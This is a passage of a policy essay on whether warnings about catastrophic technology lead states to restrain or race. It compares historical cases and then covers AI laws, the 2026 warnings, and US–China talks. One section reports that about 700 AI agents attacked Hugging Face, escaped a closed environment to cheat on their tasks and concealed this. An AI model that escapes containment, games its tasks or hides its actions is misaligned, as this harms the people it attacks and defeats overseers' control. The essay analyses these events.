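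The treaty also withstood cheating. In 2018, scientists who sampled the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. A year later, other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

### Conditions for restraint

The Soviet Union has its own row in the table because it judged germ weapons so differently from the United States. The size of each prize is a rough judgement of how large officials or researchers thought it was at the time.

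| Case | Size of the prize | Shared danger | Substitute | Could others check? | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air, 1963 | Moderate | Yes, measured in milk and teeth | Underground tests | Yes, from a distance | Yes, among the signatories |
| Germ weapons, United States, 1969 | Small | Yes, possible epidemics | Nuclear weapons | No inspections | Yes, on the available evidence |
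| Germ weapons, Soviet Union, 1971 | Large, according to their sponsors | Yes, but ignored | Nuclear weapons | No inspections | It never began |
| Genetic engineering, 1975 | Large | Suspected | The same work under safer conditions | Mostly, through funders and journals | A few years, until the risk looked small |
| Nuclear arsenals, 1987–1991 | Small for the surplus warheads | Yes, but disputed | A smaller arsenal | Yes, by satellite and inspectors | Partly; the 1987 treaty ended in 2019 |
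| CFCs, 1987 | Moderate, mostly commercial | Yes | New chemicals | Yes, by trade records and air samples | Yes, and governments tightened it |

All six cases in the table involve a shared danger, so the danger alone can't explain why five governments or groups held back and the Soviet Union didn't. The five that held back could get most of what they wanted by other means. Nuclear powers kept developing warheads through underground tests, Nixon still had nuclear missiles after renouncing biological weapons, and refrigerators could run without CFCs. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but its advisers on biological weapons promised something nuclear weapons couldn't provide.

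In the worked example on racing, a state whose rival was already racing was better off racing too, however high the risk, because the loser got nothing. If a substitute left the loser with something worth more than half of the prize, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. The United States was in that position in 1969, so it could give up biological weapons without waiting for Moscow or sending inspectors.

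Verification seems to matter most when one side still wants what the agreement bans. The 1972 convention on germ weapons had no inspectors who could have exposed Soviet cheating, whereas air samples exposed the CFC producers within a few years. Meselson told Statecraft that later talks on inspections collapsed partly because the American drug industry's association objected, although the head of one large drug company said he would have welcomed inspectors.

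The cases therefore suggest that warnings about a shared danger can produce restraint when those who must give something up expect to lose little, and that restraint lasts better when others can check it. The failure to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 fits this pattern, since the bomb then had no substitute. A failure to restrain AI that governments believed would give them a decisive advantage would also fit, because nothing can substitute for the power to impose their will on everyone else. The pattern suggests that restraint is more likely for AI that offers smaller gains, or gains that safer systems could also provide.

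None of the five public warnings seems to have started a race. But these cases were chosen because restraint followed, so they can't show how often warnings fail or backfire, and a list of warnings that governments ignored would be much longer. The cases also aren't independent, since the same two superpowers dominate three of them. Hindsight may also distort judgements of how much each prize was worth, because a weapon tends to look useless once a government has given it up. Nixon's officials saw hardly any value in germ weapons in 1969, but two years later the Soviet leadership wanted them enough to break a treaty.

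## Limits adopted after AI warnings, and the responses of 2026

Governments have adopted a few limits on AI since the public warnings of 2023. These limits are far weaker than the treaties on CFCs or nuclear tests, but most have a drafting history that helps show whether fear of catastrophe influenced them.

| Measure | Does the text name a catastrophe? | What it requires | Can officials stop a model? |
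|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models (2024) | Yes, including loss of control | Safety tests, steps to reduce risks, incident reports, protection against theft | Yes, within Europe |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes, including loss of control | A published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Yes | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
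| Biden and Xi's statement (November 2024) | Only the use of nuclear weapons | Human control of that decision, with no way to check | No |

### How the warnings entered European law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, such as hiring or policing, and set no duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The member states began adding such duties well before ChatGPT appeared, so Europe would probably have regulated these models in some form even without warnings about AI's power.

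In March 2023, while the European Parliament was writing its own version of the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The next month, a dozen members of the Parliament who were working on the Act replied that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention.

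The best evidence that the warnings influenced the Act is a phrase it shares with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the same words appear in recital 110 of the Act, which explains what legislators meant by "systemic risk". The recital also mentions models that help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves. Negotiators settled the main points of the Act about five weeks after the summit. The warnings probably didn't cause Europe to regulate general-purpose models, but they seem to have shaped which risks its rules address.

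The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules and order its model off the European market. The Act doesn't limit how much computing power a company uses or how soon it starts on the next model, so the required testing and paperwork slow development only a little. The Act also exempts AI built solely for military use. A European government that feared a rival's AI could build its own without breaking these rules.

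Commercial rivalry nearly removed the duties on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, mostly from American competitors.

### What governors removed

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, opens with legislative findings that mention catastrophic AI risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

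A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass harm. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. It mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them.

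Much the same happened in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December dropped the ban and was closer to California's law. Illinois has since also adopted a frontier-AI law.

Legislators in both states believed the warnings and wrote bills that could have delayed the release of a dangerous model. The governors kept the bills' description of the catastrophe but removed the power to prevent a release. The remaining provisions add reporting requirements and, at most, some embarrassment for a company that ignores its own plan. These provisions restrain companies only weakly, but adopting them was not a step toward racing.

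The federal government has tried to override even laws like these. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI act after xAI and the Justice Department sued. EPIC says the new version lacks many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. The federal campaign was well under way before the warnings of spring and autumn 2026.

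### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House added that both leaders saw a need to develop military AI prudently.

This is the only limit on AI that the two main rivals had agreed to by then, but warnings about superintelligence did little to bring it about. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended seeking such a promise in 2021, when its members thought general AI was decades away, and the United States had adopted the rule for its own weapons in 2022. The worry behind it was that a faulty machine might start a nuclear war, which people had feared since the introduction of early-warning radar.

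The statement also required little sacrifice. A leader who let a computer launch his missiles would give up his own power over them, so, like Nixon with germ weapons, neither president was renouncing something he was likely to want. The statement has no inspectors either, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a country's launch system still requires a human decision.

### Mythos and the governments without it

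The warnings of 2026 are a better test of whether warnings push states to race than those of 2023, because they were stronger, they came from the people building the systems, and some of those people could cite incidents.

In April, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that reportedly prompted Trump's June order, was too good at hacking to release to the public. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 June that only a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, could use it, and that Anthropic had just added 150 organizations to the group.

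Every other government was warned about a model owned by a foreign company, which chose who could use it. A government in that position could ask for access, build something similar or set limits. Asking for access is hardly racing, since a finance ministry that wants to know whether Mythos can break into its country's banks only needs to use the model for a few weeks, not own one. Limits on domestic companies would be a form of restraint, but they would not restrict a model in California.

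A government building its own equivalent of the model would best fit the critics' argument. Even then, its motive would be unclear, because a government may dislike depending on an American supplier even for a harmless product. Anthropic's refusal to sell also gave up revenue, which made its claim about the model's power more believable than an essay would have. The American chip controls had a similar effect in Beijing. So if a government did start building after April, the restriction might be a bigger cause than the warning.

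### From Hugging Face to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Martin used to help run the American government's reviews of foreign investment and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks the attack frightened the best minds in the industry in a way that earlier incidents had not. Officials who had heard only forecasts about loss of control could now read an investigation of a case.

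In early September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed him. On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that the pace should slow.

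Amodei did not ask for a pause. Martin attributes this to the fatalistic belief, common in the industry, that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Altman reasoned the same way in his 2015 email to Musk. Martin also describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, which money makes worse. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the essay. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

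This makes it harder to dismiss the September warnings as advertising, at least for these two companies, because a company about to go public does not normally tell investors that its product should improve more slowly. But Amodei also wanted to preserve the democracies' lead, so a government could accept only that part of his essay and use it as a reason to speed up AI development.

### What American leaders said

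Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, gave the reply that best fits the critics' argument. "If there are gonna be killer robots," he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." He accepted the danger and turned it into a weapon with an owner. (A robot that its makers can't control isn't American in any useful sense.)

On 13 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called losing the race to China "a threat to every single American". He was responding to Democrats who wanted him to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. The next day Trump dismissed the warnings as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

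None of the three can have learned this view from the September warnings. Trump had made global dominance in AI his official goal in his first week back in office. Johnson's House had passed its ban on state AI laws, and Cruz had led the effort to pass a similar ban in the Senate. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the American government does consider AI risky but puts technological competition first whenever it thinks about China. Her account is close to what Sears would predict.

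Their replies also included no new money, programmes or deadlines. A few months may be too short a test, though, since Einstein's letter achieved little at first.

### What they signed

On 29 September, fifteen days after his post about a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes four layers of protection that the signatories promised. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will also check it, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports.

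The Accord is voluntary, but its signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and that every company training frontier models should follow them. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter think a company that broke its promises could face lawsuits for deceptive practices, and that the promises may spread to other companies through contracts and insurance.

Of all the American responses in 2026, this one is the most plausible case of warnings helping to cause a move towards restraint. Trump had publicly leaned the other way two weeks earlier, which is the kind of evidence that would support the decision claim. But the text suggests that the incidents influenced it as much as the essay did. The monitoring is meant to prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which roughly describes what happened at Hugging Face. It was also a small shift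 for Trump, who had already chosen voluntary measures over licensing in June, and the companies had an interest in a promise that might make a law seem unnecessary. As Gan's model implies, the promise would not slow the race even if everyone kept it.

On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, most of the Accord had yet to be carried out, and the administration met the signatories to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have held a first board review.

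On the day he signed the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The two terms currently mean the same thing in law, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes the change to Trump's dislike of the word "AI". A critic might still see it as a sign that the warners' claim about AI's power has prevailed, since officials now use their most frightening word as a brand name. The order may mainly make it harder to warn about superintelligence. When Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams had to explain that he did not mean Trump's term for ordinary AI.

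Wang, who had paid for the advertisement about winning the AI war, now warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

The administration's new offices also combine the two aims. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told the laboratories to report incidents. The choice of a security official gives some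 support to Landau-Taylor's prediction of a military research programme, but collecting incident reports is a safety measure and some way from such a programme.

The Justice Department's own task force, established by a memorandum of 13 October, fits his prediction better. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that its purpose is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum treats AI as something valuable that others may steal or abuse, and the task force's stated purpose does not mention that AI might escape its owners. Trump's orders of 2025 were full of similar language, so the task force, too, would probably have been created anyway.

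### Talks with China

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue on 25 and 26 September, during Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews prints both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. Both mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a direct channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

The warnings of the previous fortnight probably did not prompt the talks, because China's government had said in May, after a summit in Beijing, that the two sides would hold talks on AI. The White House did not confirm this at the time. Biden's officials had also met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024. The September warnings may have hurried the announcement, and the incident channel looks like a response to a summer in which AI agents had attacked a real company. Such a channel would be useful even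 if the two countries were racing at full speed.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more specific in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods could help even if the countries don't trust each other much, because it reveals little about how good their own models are. The newspaper also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

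Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

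The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they widened the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to war in general. But in the same interview Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would exclude most autonomous weapons, such as a drone that picks its own target.

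Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and a promise about who gives the order to fire, and in a narrow sense he was right, since such a promise does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Both governments seem willing to restrain particular uses of AI while competing to build better versions of it.

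### Chips and a spying scandal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power on advanced chips in overseas data centres. Of Washington's actions that autumn, this was the most likely to intensify the rivalry. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

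AI warnings have no visible part in the pressure for tighter controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace that pressure to a scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was working for China. She also had a close relationship with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear. Members of both parties then demanded stricter rules.

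Before the scandal, policy had been moving the other way. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Trump talked of a race throughout, but his chip policy favored sales. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the others is unlikely to have approved them.

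China did not buy many of the chips either. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own, though he thought China was many years behind. If that is the reason, Beijing now prefers independence to better chips, and further controls can only strengthen that preference.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Congress changed more than the White House did. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By November Trahan was rewriting the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require more reports of safety incidents, and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human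 involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

A legislator who had been ready to loosen the rules in June wanted to tighten them in November, after the Hugging Face attack, the September warnings and the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many feared extinction and how many were angry about their electricity bills. Still, the legislator's change of position after the warnings and incidents fits restraint much better than racing.

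Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. Sanders justifies the bill by citing scientists who warn of losing control, so if it passed, there would be a strong case that the warnings caused it. Fithian and others want to combine a halt with a deal with China.

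Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. Ideas under discussion include independent testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze.

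For now, a binding limit on the speed of AI needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses.
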